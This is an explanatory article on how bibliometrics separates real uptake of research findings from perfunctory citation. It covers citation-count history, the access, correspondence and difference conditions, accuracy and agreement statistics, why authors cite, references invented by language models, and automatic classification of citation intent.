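# Telling real influence from perfunctory citation in AI research

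## What citations record and what counts as uptake

People who study, fund and manage science count citations to judge which works had influence. A plain count gives the same weight to a reference that led researchers to run a different experiment as to one included only because readers expect a reference at that point. Specialists in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, have tried to separate such cases since the 1960s. They have sorted citations into types by reading the surrounding text, asked authors which references mattered, trained programs to predict the answers, traced which methods grew out of which, and looked for signs of what would have happened had a finding never appeared. In AI, the distinction matters especially for interpretability research, which aims to explain how models behave or what happens inside them, and for safety research, because people in the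 field disagree about how far either has changed what others build.

### From reference list to citation count

The word "citation" has several meanings. In *Characterizing in-text citations in scientific articles*, Boyack, van Eck and colleagues (2017) call an item in a bibliography a *reference* and each mention of it in the body of the paper an *in-text citation*. The sentence or sentences around the mention are the *citation context*. A *citation count* is the number of papers in a given database whose bibliographies contain a work. It includes no information about the mentions, so it rises by one whether a paper's authors discuss the work on every page or name it once in a list of ten works.

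Most references are mentioned only once. Across more than five million articles, Boyack and colleagues found an average of 1.57 mentions per reference. The review *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes a smaller set of 350 articles, in which 74.3% of 11,327 references appeared in the text only once. Works that authors mention once also tend to have much higher citation counts than works they mention repeatedly. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (2025) reports that the average for highly cited papers fell from 1.8 mentions per citing paper in 2000 to 1.4 in 2016. High citation counts therefore come largely from single mentions. A single mention can still reflect real influence, since authors may name the software that ran their whole experiment just once, in the methods section, but the count doesn't distinguish such mentions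 from perfunctory ones.

Citation counts come from an index compiled from papers' references. In *The Citation Culture*, Wouters (1999) describes compiling this index as an inversion. A bibliography belongs to the citing paper and shows what its authors chose to refer to. The compiler takes a very large number of bibliographies and re-sorts their entries by the work they point to, so that each entry becomes an attribute of the cited work. This adds no information, but it makes a fact about how one group wrote its paper look like a fact about how another group's work fared. Wouters credits Derek de Solla Price, a founder of the quantitative study of science, with first asking for separate terms, so that a paper gives references and receives citations.

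The citation index began as a search tool. Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, modelled it on Shepard's Citations, which American lawyers use to look up later decisions that affect a case. He wanted scientists to find criticisms of a paper before they relied on it, and later recalled in *Citation Indexes for Retrieval and Research Evaluation* that the primary aim was better retrieval. But the 1955 article also suggested that an index could help historians measure an article's influence, or "impact factor". As a trial, Garfield checked more than 500 articles in an endocrinology journal and found 23 that cited Hans Selye's well-known 1946 paper on how the body adapts to stress. He noted that many of the references were general and told the reader little or nothing, and that several articles listed Selye's paper in the bibliography but never mentioned it in the text. He still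 concluded that Selye's influence on all their authors was "quite apparent". Selye may have influenced them all, but when an article's text never mentions his paper, the index entry shows only that the paper was in the bibliography.

Citation counts still came to stand for influence, partly because of the convention that authors profess to follow. Nicolaisen, in *Citation Analysis*, describes the traditional view that references should identify the people whose concepts, methods or equipment inspired the research or were used in it. If everyone followed this convention, counting references would measure intellectual debts. Counts also seemed to work. Cronin (1984), in *The Role and Significance of Citations in Scientific Communication*, reviews studies in which high counts went together with Nobel prizes, other awards and reputation. Critics replied that most such studies generalised from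 eminent scientists to all scientists. Moreover, a correlation over whole careers doesn't show that any one citation reflects influence. A scientist with thousands of citations may be very influential even if most of them are perfunctory, as long as perfunctory citations tend to go to influential work. Such doubts did little to slow the use of counts. Cronin (2013), in *From Signtometrics to Scientometrics*, calls it a short journey from indexing citations to evaluating people by them, and Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, list hiring, promotion, grants and prizes among the decisions that now draw on counts.

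### Three conditions for uptake

Sorting individual citations requires a precise definition of influence. In *Measuring academic influence*, Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015) define a reference as influential if it led to one of the citing paper's core contributions, whether an idea, a method, an experiment or a new problem to work on. Only proximate influences count. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* has influenced today's evolutionary biologists, but it did not directly prompt their latest papers. The label applies to a pair of papers, since the same work may influence one citing paper and not another.

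*Uptake* is narrower in one respect and wider in another. It concerns a specific finding, where a paper may contain several, and it covers any choice in the later research, whether or not that choice became a core contribution. A finding has uptake in a later work when it changed a choice there, such as the question, the method or the design. Three conditions have to hold together:

- **Access:** the researchers knew the finding before they made the choice. They may have heard of it in a talk or through another paper.
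- **Correspondence:** the choice matches something specific in the finding, and more than its general topic.
- **Difference:** without the finding, they would have chosen otherwise.

Historians of ideas apply similar tests before they say that one thinker influenced another. The later thinker knew the earlier one's work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and would not have arrived at it alone. The last of these is very hard to show. Art historians meet the same problem when a painter had seen an older picture and then painted something like it, because the likeness may be a coincidence. Access and correspondence together are not enough for uptake. Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, finds the concept of influence itself odd, since it implies a link too close for chance but looser than full causation. The difference condition keeps some of that looseness, because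 it requires that the choice depended on the finding but allows that it depended on other things too.

A citation guarantees none of the three conditions, not even access. Zhu and colleagues report that more than 300 papers cite a paper by Gerard Salton, a pioneer of information retrieval, that does not exist. Somebody had mixed up the references to two separate papers. Uptake doesn't guarantee a citation either. Cronin quotes a 1967 complaint by Kenneth May that authors forget their sources, or follow the widespread custom of leaving out "obvious" ones. Citation counts can therefore overstate or understate uptake.

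Several other relations between two works resemble uptake. The most common is attention, where people read, discuss and list a finding but then do what they would have done anyway. Endorsement also differs from uptake, because researchers can believe a result without acting on it, or act on a result they disbelieve. For example, a team that designs an experiment to refute a finding has taken its question from that finding, so a critical citation may also record uptake.

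An author can credit earlier work for priority without having been influenced by it at all. Darwin named two earlier writers, Wells and Matthew, as having had the idea of natural selection before him, and said that neither had influenced his views. Matthew's idea was close to Darwin's and deserved the credit, but Darwin said he had not seen it because it was published in such an out-of-the-way place. TalkOrigins, a website on evolution, adds that Darwin's notebooks show what he was reading and roughly when, and that they undercut many claims that he stole ideas from precursors.

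A *baseline* is an earlier method that researchers compare with their new one in experiments. Its use is hard to classify because researchers must know the earlier method well enough to run it, and the comparison would look different without it, but the new method would be the same. Baseline use therefore counts as uptake only where the comparison changed the researchers' own question, method or design. Where it did not, the citation is still not perfunctory. A *perfunctory citation* is one the citing work did not need, so removing it would leave the research unchanged, whereas removing a baseline takes away part of the experiment. Many other citations are also neither uptake nor perfunctory.

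### One finding and four citations

An invented example shows how a citation can meet some of the conditions without meeting others. Suppose a group trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the model will refuse a request. The model computes its output in a series of layers, and the probe works well on the middle layers and poorly on the last one. Four later papers cite this finding.

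A team introduces its paper on a new training method by saying that interpretability has made progress, and cites a dozen papers, including this one. The team may have read the abstract, or may have copied the whole list of references from another paper's introduction. Nothing in the training method resembles the cited finding.

Another team built a monitor that detects refusals from a middle layer. They chose that layer because their software already stored its activity. While they were writing up the work, a colleague mentioned the finding, and they added a sentence saying that earlier work supports the choice. Their choice matches the finding exactly, but they learned of it too late for it to affect the design.

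One team built its own refusal detector, which uses only the model's written output, and ran the probe as a baseline. The team knew the finding in detail and the comparison matches it, but the detector does not draw on the finding.

The remaining team had planned to monitor the last layer, but moved the monitor to the middle layers after reading the finding.

| Citation | Access | Correspondence | Difference | Verdict |
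|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an introductory list | Uncertain | No | No | Perfunctory |
| As a justification added after the design was fixed | No, learned too late | Yes | No | Perfunctory |
| As a baseline | Yes | In the comparison only | Not in the detector | Neither |
| As the reason for a design choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uptake |

An index would record four citations here, only one of which is uptake. The problem is hard because the real reason and a justification added later can appear in print as the same sentence: "We monitor the middle layers, following earlier work." If the team with the stored activity had already known the finding but still chose its layer for convenience, even a dated reading list would not reveal that the finding had no effect on the choice. Access and correspondence would both hold, and only difference would fail.

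### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Anyone who sorts citations in bulk has to check the sorting against labels. An *author label* is a judgment by someone who wrote the citing paper, and a *third-party label* comes from another reader or from a program. In another invented example, authors label 100 of their citations, calling 10 uptake and 90 not. A program then labels the same 100 and marks 12 as uptake, including 6 of the authors' 10.

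*Precision* is the share of the program's marks that are right, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of the true cases that the program found, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55 and stays low if either one is low. For the other category, the program assigned 88 citations, 84 of them correctly, and 90 actually belonged there, so precision is 0.95, recall is 0.93 and F1 is 0.94. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over the categories, here 0.74.

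F1 is needed here because uptake is rare. The program agrees with the authors on 90 citations out of 100, but so would a program that never marked anything as uptake. That second program's F1 would be 0 for uptake and 0.95 for the rest, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. The first program's macro-F1 is 0.74, but even that somewhat overstates how well it does, because half the citations it marks as uptake are not.

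Agreement between two human readers needs a similar correction. Let one reader mark 10 of the 100 citations as uptake and another mark 12, with 6 in common. They agree on those 6 and on 84 others, so observed agreement is 0.90. Two people who scattered their marks at random, at the same rates, would agree on uptake in 0.10 × 0.12 of cases and on its absence in 0.90 × 0.88, which comes to 0.804. *Cohen's kappa* is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the readers achieved:

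kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, but readers can agree and still be wrong. Two readers who both believe the late justification raise kappa by making the same mistake, and a program trained on their labels scores well by repeating it.

### Which condition each kind of evidence can reach

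A citation count gives weak evidence of access and no evidence of the other two conditions. The citation context gives better evidence of correspondence, because a reader can see which part of the finding the authors name and compare it with what they did. The *citation function*, which is the citation's role in the text, such as giving background or naming a method, also helps to show correspondence. Neither usually shows when the authors made the choice. *Method descent*, the relation between a method and the earlier methods it extends, adapts or contains, gives even stronger evidence of correspondence. Reused code also proves access, though another method might have worked just as well. Dated records such as notebooks, research plans and code histories are the best evidence of access.

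Citing authors can testify about all three conditions, but more reliably about some than others. They may remember when they came across a finding, but they can only report a belief about whether it made a difference, since they never saw what they would have done without it. Zhu and colleagues, who rely on author labels, concede that authors may call a paper influential because it is popular or respected, or may deny an influence out of professional jealousy or because they never noticed it. Skinner is more skeptical, arguing that such testimony establishes only that a person claimed to have been influenced. The person may have had the idea from an intermediary and named a more fashionable source. He saw no way to turn testimony into evidence about the influence itself. That seems too strong for living researchers, who can produce drafts and code histories to check their memories against,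 but such records are mainly evidence of access and the order of events. Evidence about whether the finding made a difference has to come largely from other sources, such as what comparable teams chose before it appeared or without having heard of it.

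## Perfunctory citation and the reasons authors cite

In 1975 the physicist Michael Moravcsik and his co-author Poovanalingam Murugesan tried to identify citations that made no difference, using only the text of the citing papers. Earlier schemes had mostly left such citations out. In 1965 the information scientist Lipetz, who wanted citation indexes to return fewer useless results, had listed 29 possible relations between a citing and a cited paper, but just one, "noted only", came close to describing them. Moravcsik and Murugesan called these citations *perfunctory*, a term that is still used and still ambiguous.

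### The 1975 scheme

The scheme consists of four pairs of labels, which Cronin sets out in his review.

| Question about the citation | Labels |
|---|---|
| What did the authors cite? | *Conceptual* (a theory or idea) or *operational* (a tool, method or technique) |
| Did the paper need it? | *Organic* (essential) or *perfunctory* (not essential) |
| How does the new work relate to the old? | *Evolutionary* (builds on it) or *juxtapositional* (offers an alternative) |
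| Do the authors treat the old work as correct? | *Confirmative* (yes) or *negational* (no, or they dispute it) |

A citation can have at most one label from each pair. For example, if physicists used and extended a calculating technique from an earlier paper, their citation of that paper would be operational, organic, evolutionary and confirmative.

Moravcsik and Murugesan applied the scheme to thirty articles on theoretical high-energy physics from *Physical Review* and judged 41% of the citations perfunctory. Chubin and Moitra replied the same year with six non-overlapping classes. They found only 20% perfunctory in a sample of articles and letters from the same field, though they thought the two studies agreed in spirit. Their scheme had a separate class for "additional" references, which were supplementary but not perfunctory, and this may explain some of the 21-point difference. The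 share depends on the categories used as well as on how physicists cite. In *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) reported that tests of reproducibility strengthened the original scheme. They also extended it to other specialties in theoretical physics.

### Two claims in one word

Calling a citation "perfunctory" can mean that the text does not need the reference, or that the cited work had no influence on the authors. A competent reader can check the first claim by removing the reference and seeing whether the argument still holds. The second claim is about what influenced the authors before they wrote the paper.

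Whether a paper's argument needs a reference doesn't show whether the source influenced the research. Suppose a physicist reads a paper as a student, spends three years on the question it raised, and then cites it in a list of six in her opening sentence. Her argument doesn't need the reference, but she would not have started the project without that paper. Suppose a colleague who has finished his experiments needs support for a claim about a material's melting point, and finds a source the night before the deadline. His text needs that reference, although the source had no effect on his research.

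Moravcsik and Murugesan also described *redundant* citations, where an author cites several papers that make more or less the same point, often to satisfy everyone with a claim to priority. A citation is redundant only because of the others cited with it, whereas a perfunctory citation would be perfunctory on its own. Influence is especially hard to infer from a redundant list, because the text needs only one of the papers and the author may have learned the point from any of them, or from none.

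The 41% is therefore an estimate of the share of references that could be removed without loss to the text. It would also be an estimate of the share that had no influence on the work only if authors reliably cited their real sources in places where the text needs them, and whether they do depends on why they cite.

### Debt, persuasion and symbols

One explanation, that authors cite to acknowledge a debt, goes back to Robert Merton, the sociologist who described science as a community with its own norms, and to Norman Kaplan, who applied Merton's ideas to footnotes in 1965. *Taking the Measure of Science* (Cozzens, 1981) reconstructs the argument. Scientists want recognition for original work, but to get it they must publish, which lets anyone use their ideas and claim them. An informal agreement to name sources lowers that risk for everybody, so each citation gives credit in return for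 using an idea. Disputes over missing citations suggest that scientists do consider this credit owed. In opiate receptor research, Cozzens found that people wrote to an under-cited colleague to say they recognised the achievement.

Kaplan himself doubted that citations accurately acknowledged scientists' intellectual debts. He pointed out that reference lists are much shorter than a list of everything that influenced a scientist would be.

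Nigel Gilbert started from the same reward system in 1977 but concluded that references help authors persuade their readers. Scientists earn recognition for results that others see as new, important and true, and readers can't judge this from the results alone. Authors therefore cite work that their audience already thinks important and correct, and they cite some work in order to attack it. They may also cite respected papers to "shine in their reflected glory", even if those papers have little to do with their own. This easily explains perfunctory and critical citations, which are harder to explain if citations are seen as a way to give credit.

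Zuckerman defended the debt account by arguing that a paper can lend authority only if other scientists have already judged it sound and consequential. An author who cites purely for effect would then still be pointing to work of real merit. Woo and Walsh (2024), who recount this argument in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, accept it where people have read the paper. But they note that a paper's authority may come from the journal's reputation, in which case neither author nor reader needs to know what the paper contains. Tahamtan and Bornmann summarise Nicolaisen's view that authors also cite honestly because they fear criticism from their peers, though this requires peers to check the citations.

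Statistical studies have done little to settle why authors cite. Baldi (1998) found that astrophysicists were more likely to cite relevant, high-quality papers and no more likely to cite high-status authors, which supports the view that citations acknowledge intellectual debt. But they were also less likely to cite women, which does not support that view. Woo and Walsh add that Baldi measured an article's relevance by its number of figures and tables, and its quality by its citation count. Using citation counts to measure quality is close to circular in a study of what gets cited.

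Henry Small asked in 1978 what a citation means, a slightly different question from why authors cite. A footnote number directs the reader to a document and also attaches the surrounding words to it. If enough authors attach the same words, the document becomes a standard symbol for an idea, much as a technical term does. In passages citing very highly cited chemistry papers, Small found that authors described a given paper in the same terms 87% of the time overall. He considered works with only a citation or two to be their authors' private symbols.

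Small argued that a cited work serves as a symbol whatever the author's motive, since even an author who adds references haphazardly after writing has to put each one next to particular words. Cronin quotes Morman's objection that Small never explains why authors choose one work rather than another as the symbol. Cozzens thought the three accounts of citation compatible, and as descriptions of behaviour they are, since an author can use one reference to acknowledge a debt, impress a referee and invoke a standard symbol. But a citation is evidence of uptake only under the account in which authors cite to acknowledge debts.

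### What the accounts imply about famous papers

If authors cite to credit work they used, a famous paper is one that many researchers used, and its citation count is a fair measure of influence. If they cite to persuade, famous papers become more famous, because authors cite what readers respect and each new citation adds to that respect. From this, Cozzens drew the testable prediction that the references least related to a paper's substance should go, on average, to the most cited works, and that obscure works should matter more to the papers that cite them. If authors cite papers as symbols, they should describe a famous paper in nearly the same words each time and stop citing it once a phrase can replace the citation.

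Some evidence fits the persuasion account, including the high citation counts of works that get only a single mention. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted the citations in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 by attitude. Works that authors merely mentioned had 670 citations on average, works they drew on for support had 583, and works they disputed or tried to beat had 322. But the merely mentioned works included large benchmark papers, and a team that tested its system on a benchmark did need that benchmark. In surveys, citing authors have also credited the most cited works with more influence.

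Two famous cases are hard for any of the accounts to explain. Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein concentration received more than 10,000 citations in 1979 alone, and its total had risen in every annual edition of the *Science Citation Index*. Geologists, by contrast, absorbed plate tectonics so completely that they stopped citing the papers that established it, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. On the debt account, the geologists should have kept citing those papers. Gilbert expected researchers to stop citing well-known work once everyone accepted it, but everyone had accepted Lowry's method too, and Cozzens asks why Lowry's paper should stay persuasive when the plate tectonics papers did not. Small's account explains the difference somewhat better, because "plate tectonics" is a complete name for the theory, while biochemists still need "Lowry" as a short way to say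 which protein test they ran.

Cozzens calls citations to Lowry "knee-jerk references", which authors give out of custom and without thought. But a laboratory that chose Lowry's method because of the paper was influenced by it, even if the researchers cited it without thinking.

### Classics, copied references and retracted papers

Once a paper becomes a symbol, authors can start citing it for something other than what it says. Cozzens found that authors cited Kaplan's article mostly as a critique of citation analysis, although its main argument was about how citation rules support the norms of science. Another example comes from the search for the opiate receptor, the site in the brain on which opium-like drugs act. Three years before the discovery, one group published a paper with negative results on whether the receptor existed. The discoverers cited it for those results and for its experimental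 method. After the question of priority was settled, other scientists began to praise the paper, and it became one of five that they cited interchangeably for "the discovery of the opiate receptor". Most of the paper's citations come from this later period and don't refer to anything it reported.

Authors cite some classics for many different ideas. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a study of 328 papers citing a book by the organisation theorist Karl Weick. The most cited idea, "enactment", accounted for only 16.6% of the citing passages, compared with Small's 87% in chemistry. In a similar study of Walsh and Ungson's paper on organisational memory, just 3.4% of 496 passages were critical. The citation count of a classic like these therefore adds up mostly uncritical references to many different ideas.

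Such drift is not necessarily a failure. A writer on the Experimental Philosophy Blog imagines a research culture in which theorists hope others will improve their theory so much that people keep using it, and perhaps citing the original paper, while almost nobody knows what that paper said. The theory would have had a great deal of influence. But someone tracing a specific finding would go wrong, because the later researchers took up somebody else's improved version.

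Authors may also cite papers they have never opened. May's 1967 list of citation faults included copying other people's references without having used them. Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to estimate from misprints how common this is. If many papers give the same wrong page number for a source, their authors probably copied the entry from one another, since independent errors would rarely match. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Simkin and Roychowdhury's conclusion that authors copy a substantial fraction of citations from secondary sources without consulting the original.

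A shared misprint is good evidence that someone copied a bibliography entry, but weak evidence that they didn't read the paper, because a person can read a paper carefully and still paste its details from a colleague's file. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable replies, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made bibliography entries without checking them. That habit would spread misprints even among people who had read everything they cited. The misprint method is therefore much better evidence of how authors assemble bibliographies than of what they read.

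Retracted papers seem to offer a cleaner test, because a careful author who knew of a retraction would be unlikely to rely on the paper without comment. Woo and Walsh studied citations to 2,123 retracted articles in 94,871 later articles and found that between 38% and 44% of the citations came after the retraction. These late citations came disproportionately from fields distant from the retracted paper's own, and the pattern was much stronger for papers in high-status journals. Woo and Walsh conclude that some authors searching in unfamiliar fields rely on surface signs, such as the topic and the journal's name, perhaps ignoring the details.

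That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and part of it has another explanation. Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) followed a clinical trial with falsified data that still attracted positive citations eleven years after its retraction. They partly blame digital libraries, which communicate retractions badly, so someone could read such a paper closely without learning that it had been retracted. A citation made after retraction can also reflect real influence. If a team designed its own trial around the falsified one, the paper influenced that team heavily, and the retraction makes that influence more worrying.

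### Citations written by language models

Garfield discussed as early as 1964 whether computers might one day generate citations without the author's involvement. Language models now can, and their most visible failure is inventing references. Fabricated references are older than language models, however. Cronin retells how the psychologist Cyril Burt approved a 1951 bibliography containing nonexistent publications.

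Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440. The best model invented 14% of its references and the worst 95%. Invalid references are much rarer in published papers. The team used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from AI and security venues between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530, which sixteen people then checked by hand over about a month. They found 739 invalid, or roughly one in 3,000 of all the references. In 2025, 1.61% of papers had at least one invalid reference, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Authors must be getting most of their references elsewhere or catching most of the ones models invent. They can't count on referees to catch them, since 76.7% of the reviewers surveyed said they did not check references thoroughly.

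Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They looked for references whose titles did not exist at the cited location, ignoring small errors. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, across 13 of 353 papers. Some were garbled versions of real titles, and others matched no real title. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no paper disclosed using it for citations, so the only evidence linking the errors to language models is their timing. Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear. They could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one, although it still added words to titles and got authors and identifiers wrong.

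A real but arbitrary reference is much harder to spot than an invented one. Liu and colleagues tested what models cite when they replace a human author. They took 63,944 passages from the same 1,746 papers and deleted the sentence containing the citation from each. They gave six models the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. Each model had to write the missing sentence and choose real papers to cite in it. Without seeing which papers were cited, a separate model labelled each human and machine sentence as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.60.

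The human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, and the models 11% to 17%. Five of the six models wrote more supporting sentences than the humans' 21%, with GPT-5.1 highest at 41%. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's version was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and was supporting in 12% to 31%. Supporting sentences became contrasting in 4% to 8% of cases. The models also chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the humans chose.

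A second judging model found even fewer contrasting sentences, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. But "contrasting" here includes naming a baseline that the new method beats, so a shortfall doesn't always mean less criticism. Authors usually disagree with an earlier result because of their own findings, and the models saw only two sentences of each paper. They might have disagreed more often with the full draft. Newer models have since overtaken all six, and in practice authors edit what a model writes.

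In all three accounts of citing, a person chooses the reference. A reference that a model supplied acknowledges a debt only if the authors had used the work. It can still persuade readers, who respond to it in the same way whoever picked it. Well-known papers may become more fixed as symbols if models keep choosing them. Uptake is also possible, since a model may suggest a paper early in a project and the authors may read it and change their design.

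The assumption mainly supplied some evidence that at least one author had come across the cited work. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the text preserves little of that evidence. The research in all 1,746 papers was finished before any model filled a gap, so no reference that a model newly introduced could have influenced it. Yet the judge labelled as many as two in five of one model's sentences as "supporting", a category for cited work whose methods, evidence or findings align with the paper's own.

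## Classifying citations by their function in the text

The judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was sorting citations by function, a standard task also called citation intent classification. The method scales to millions of papers because it needs only the text of the citing paper. Its main weakness is that it relies on this text, which authors write after they have made most of their research choices.

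### From a paper to a set of labels

A program first has to find each in-text citation, match it to an entry in the bibliography and extract the words around it, known as the citation context. Larsen and Jurowetzki (2025), in *Using reasoning for citation context classification*, explain that this is fairly easy when a publisher supplies XML, a format whose tags mark every citation and link it to the bibliography. It is less accurate with LaTeX source files and hardest with PDFs. Tahamtan and Bornmann credit the spread of XML with making large studies possible. Before that, researchers mostly read the papers themselves and kept their samples small.

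Next, researchers choose categories, write instructions and have people label a sample. Larsen and Jurowetzki started from a 2020 biomedical article and the papers that cite it. They had no access to biomedical students, so they hired two master's students in information technology. For each citation, the students copied the sentence, noted the section, picked one of ten categories and rated their own confidence. Half of their 585 labels were "background/perfunctory", which covers works that a paper mentions as part of the literature without analysing or comparing them. This category includes both background that readers need and citations the paper could drop. The students were highly confident in 87% of their labels, but in only 9 of the 20 "method" labels.

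To measure agreement, researchers have several people label the same citations and compute a statistic such as kappa. If agreement is low, they can rewrite the instructions, merge categories or discuss the difficult cases. Karaca and Eravcı (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs*, found that their annotators differed over which citations supported earlier work and which disputed it. They then let annotators see suggestions from GPT and Gemini models before choosing a final label. This may well raise agreement, but it also shifts the labels towards the models' answers, which inflates those models' scores when researchers test them on the same labels.

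Researchers can *fine-tune* a language model, adjusting its parameters on the labelled examples, or *prompt* one, giving it instructions with no examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). They test the classifier on labelled citations they held back, and if the score is good enough, they run it on the whole collection. Nobody checks most of the resulting labels. Analysts can correct totals for a classifier's known error rates, but this doesn't tell them which individual labels are wrong.

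### Six classes, three classes and several at once

Most recent work uses one of two labelled datasets. ACL-ARC (Jurgens et al., 2018) has 1,941 citations from 186 computational linguistics papers, sorted into six classes. SciCite (Cohan et al., 2019) has about 11,000 citations from computer science and the life sciences, sorted into three. The invented sentences below show how the schemes differ.

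| Invented sentence | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| "We train our probe on the prompts that Alder (2023) collected." | Uses | Method |
| "Birch (2024) found that refusal detectors miss paraphrased requests, so we study paraphrases." | Motivation | Background |
| "Our detector misses fewer requests than Cole's (2024)." | Comparison or contrast | Result |

The other ACL-ARC classes are background, extension (the authors improve or adapt the cited work) and future work (they may pursue it later). SciCite's "method" class covers any use of a method, tool, approach or dataset, so it does not separate downloading a dataset from rebuilding someone else's algorithm. Its "background" class includes citations that explain why a problem matters, so the sentence about Birch is grouped with general remarks about the field. This is a serious loss for anyone looking for uptake, because that sentence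 is the only one of the three in which the authors say that a finding gave them their research question.

The finer scheme also leaves some classes with few examples. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (Bezerra, Silva and Amancio, 2025) reports that background makes up 51% of ACL-ARC, while extension and motivation make up 4% and 5%. There are only 72 examples of extension and 88 of motivation to split between training and testing. SciCite's smallest class, result, has 1,491 examples.

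Both datasets give each citation one label, and classifiers are usually shown one sentence. Another invented passage shows what this can miss: "Dunn (2024) trains a probe on the middle layers. It is cheap and accurate. We apply it to a larger model and add a second probe for partial refusals." The first sentence contains the citation and looks like background on its own, but the last shows that the authors both used and extended Dunn's probe. MultiCite, a 2022 dataset from Lauscher, Ko and colleagues, allows for such cases by letting a context run over several sentences and carry several labels. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) summarises the result as showing that real citations are often of this kind and that single-sentence, single-label datasets don't capture them.

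How often the extra sentences matter probably varies by field and by scheme. Larsen and Jurowetzki's students thought the citing sentence was enough in 80% of cases. In 17% they wanted one or more earlier sentences, and in 3% later ones. But the students were outsiders to biomedicine and may not have noticed when they needed more context. Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, takes the variety of schemes as a sign that researchers haven't agreed on how to define the functions, and suspects that single labels oversimplify. CiteFuncRanker, a 2026 system, has a language model compare possible functions in pairs and rank them rather than choose just one.

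### From cue phrases to fine-tuned models

Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar built an early automatic classifier in 2006 using 2,829 citations from 116 computational linguistics papers. Tahamtan and Bornmann report in their review that its accuracy was at least 75% for function and 83% for the authors' attitude (positive, negative or neutral). Jurgens and colleagues' classifier used features of each citation's wording, grammar, topic and position, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.53 on the six ACL-ARC classes.

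Cohan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict citation function while also predicting whether a sentence needs a citation and which section it comes from. The labels for the two extra tasks come from the papers themselves, so nobody has to add them by hand, and training on them taught the network something about how scientific papers are organised. It scored 0.68 on ACL-ARC and 0.84 on SciCite. Later work mostly fine-tuned SciBERT, an *encoder* (a language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier to use) trained on more than a million scientific papers. By 2025, CiteFusion, which combines several encoders, had reached 0.76 on ACL-ARC and 0.90 on SciCite.

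Bezerra, Silva and Amancio did better still on ACL-ARC, with an F1 of 0.82, by also training on unlabelled citations and artificial examples. The same design scored 0.26 on another dataset, 3C, which uses the same six classes. The best entry in the competition 3C was built for scored only 0.34. Unlike ACL-ARC, 3C has labels supplied by the citing authors and covers many disciplines, and either difference could explain the drop. A high score on ACL-ARC is evidence that a program can imitate the ACL-ARC annotators, but it may be weak evidence that the program would agree with the people who wrote the citations.

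### Prompting instead of training

Fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands of labelled citations, but a general language model might be able to classify citations from instructions alone. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* with twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ran 3,841 experiments, varying the instructions, the number of examples and the degree of randomness. The best macro-F1 scores were 0.64 on ACL-ARC and 0.78 on SciCite, both from Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the same model raised these to 0.68 and 0.87.

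*Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification*, another 2026 paper, by Vodička, Šmíd and colleagues, varied how much text around each citation the models saw. Bezerra and Amancio report that zero-shot scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.48, depending on the model and the amount of text, and that a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters again did best, at 0.73.

In their own study, from November 2026, Bezerra and Amancio examined what information a prompted model needs. They tested eight open-weight models of 8 to 20 billion parameters on ACL-ARC and SciCite, giving each model four kinds of input in turn. For a fair comparison, they kept only test citations for which every kind of information was available, which left 92 from ACL-ARC and 1,466 from SciCite. The table gives the macro-F1 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they tested most fully. Each range covers prompts with different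 numbers of examples.

| What the model saw | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| The citation sentence | 0.59–0.62 | 0.73–0.76 |
| The sentence, both abstracts and author names | 0.46–0.51 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Both abstracts | 0.20–0.26 | 0.42–0.43 |
| Author names | 0.12–0.19 | 0.25–0.35 |

All eight models did better with the citation sentence than without it on both datasets. Adding abstracts and names to the sentence seldom helped. On SciCite with three examples, it reduced the score by 0.025, a small but statistically significant loss. The losses on ACL-ARC looked larger but could be chance in a sample of 92. Bezerra and Amancio conclude that a citation's function depends on the act of citing and can't be determined from the cited work. This makes sense, since one team may cite a paper as background while another uses it as a tool.

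They also checked whether the models were recognising famous papers from their training data. If so, the models should have done better on highly cited works when given only author names, but they did not. Adding a definition and an example sentence for each label raised the SciCite score by 0.095 in one model and 0.028 in the other.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were no more accurate and took between 22 and 653 times as long per citation as the fastest model. Bezerra and Amancio estimate that labelling a million citations on one graphics processor would take about five hours with the fastest models and about 140 days with the slowest.

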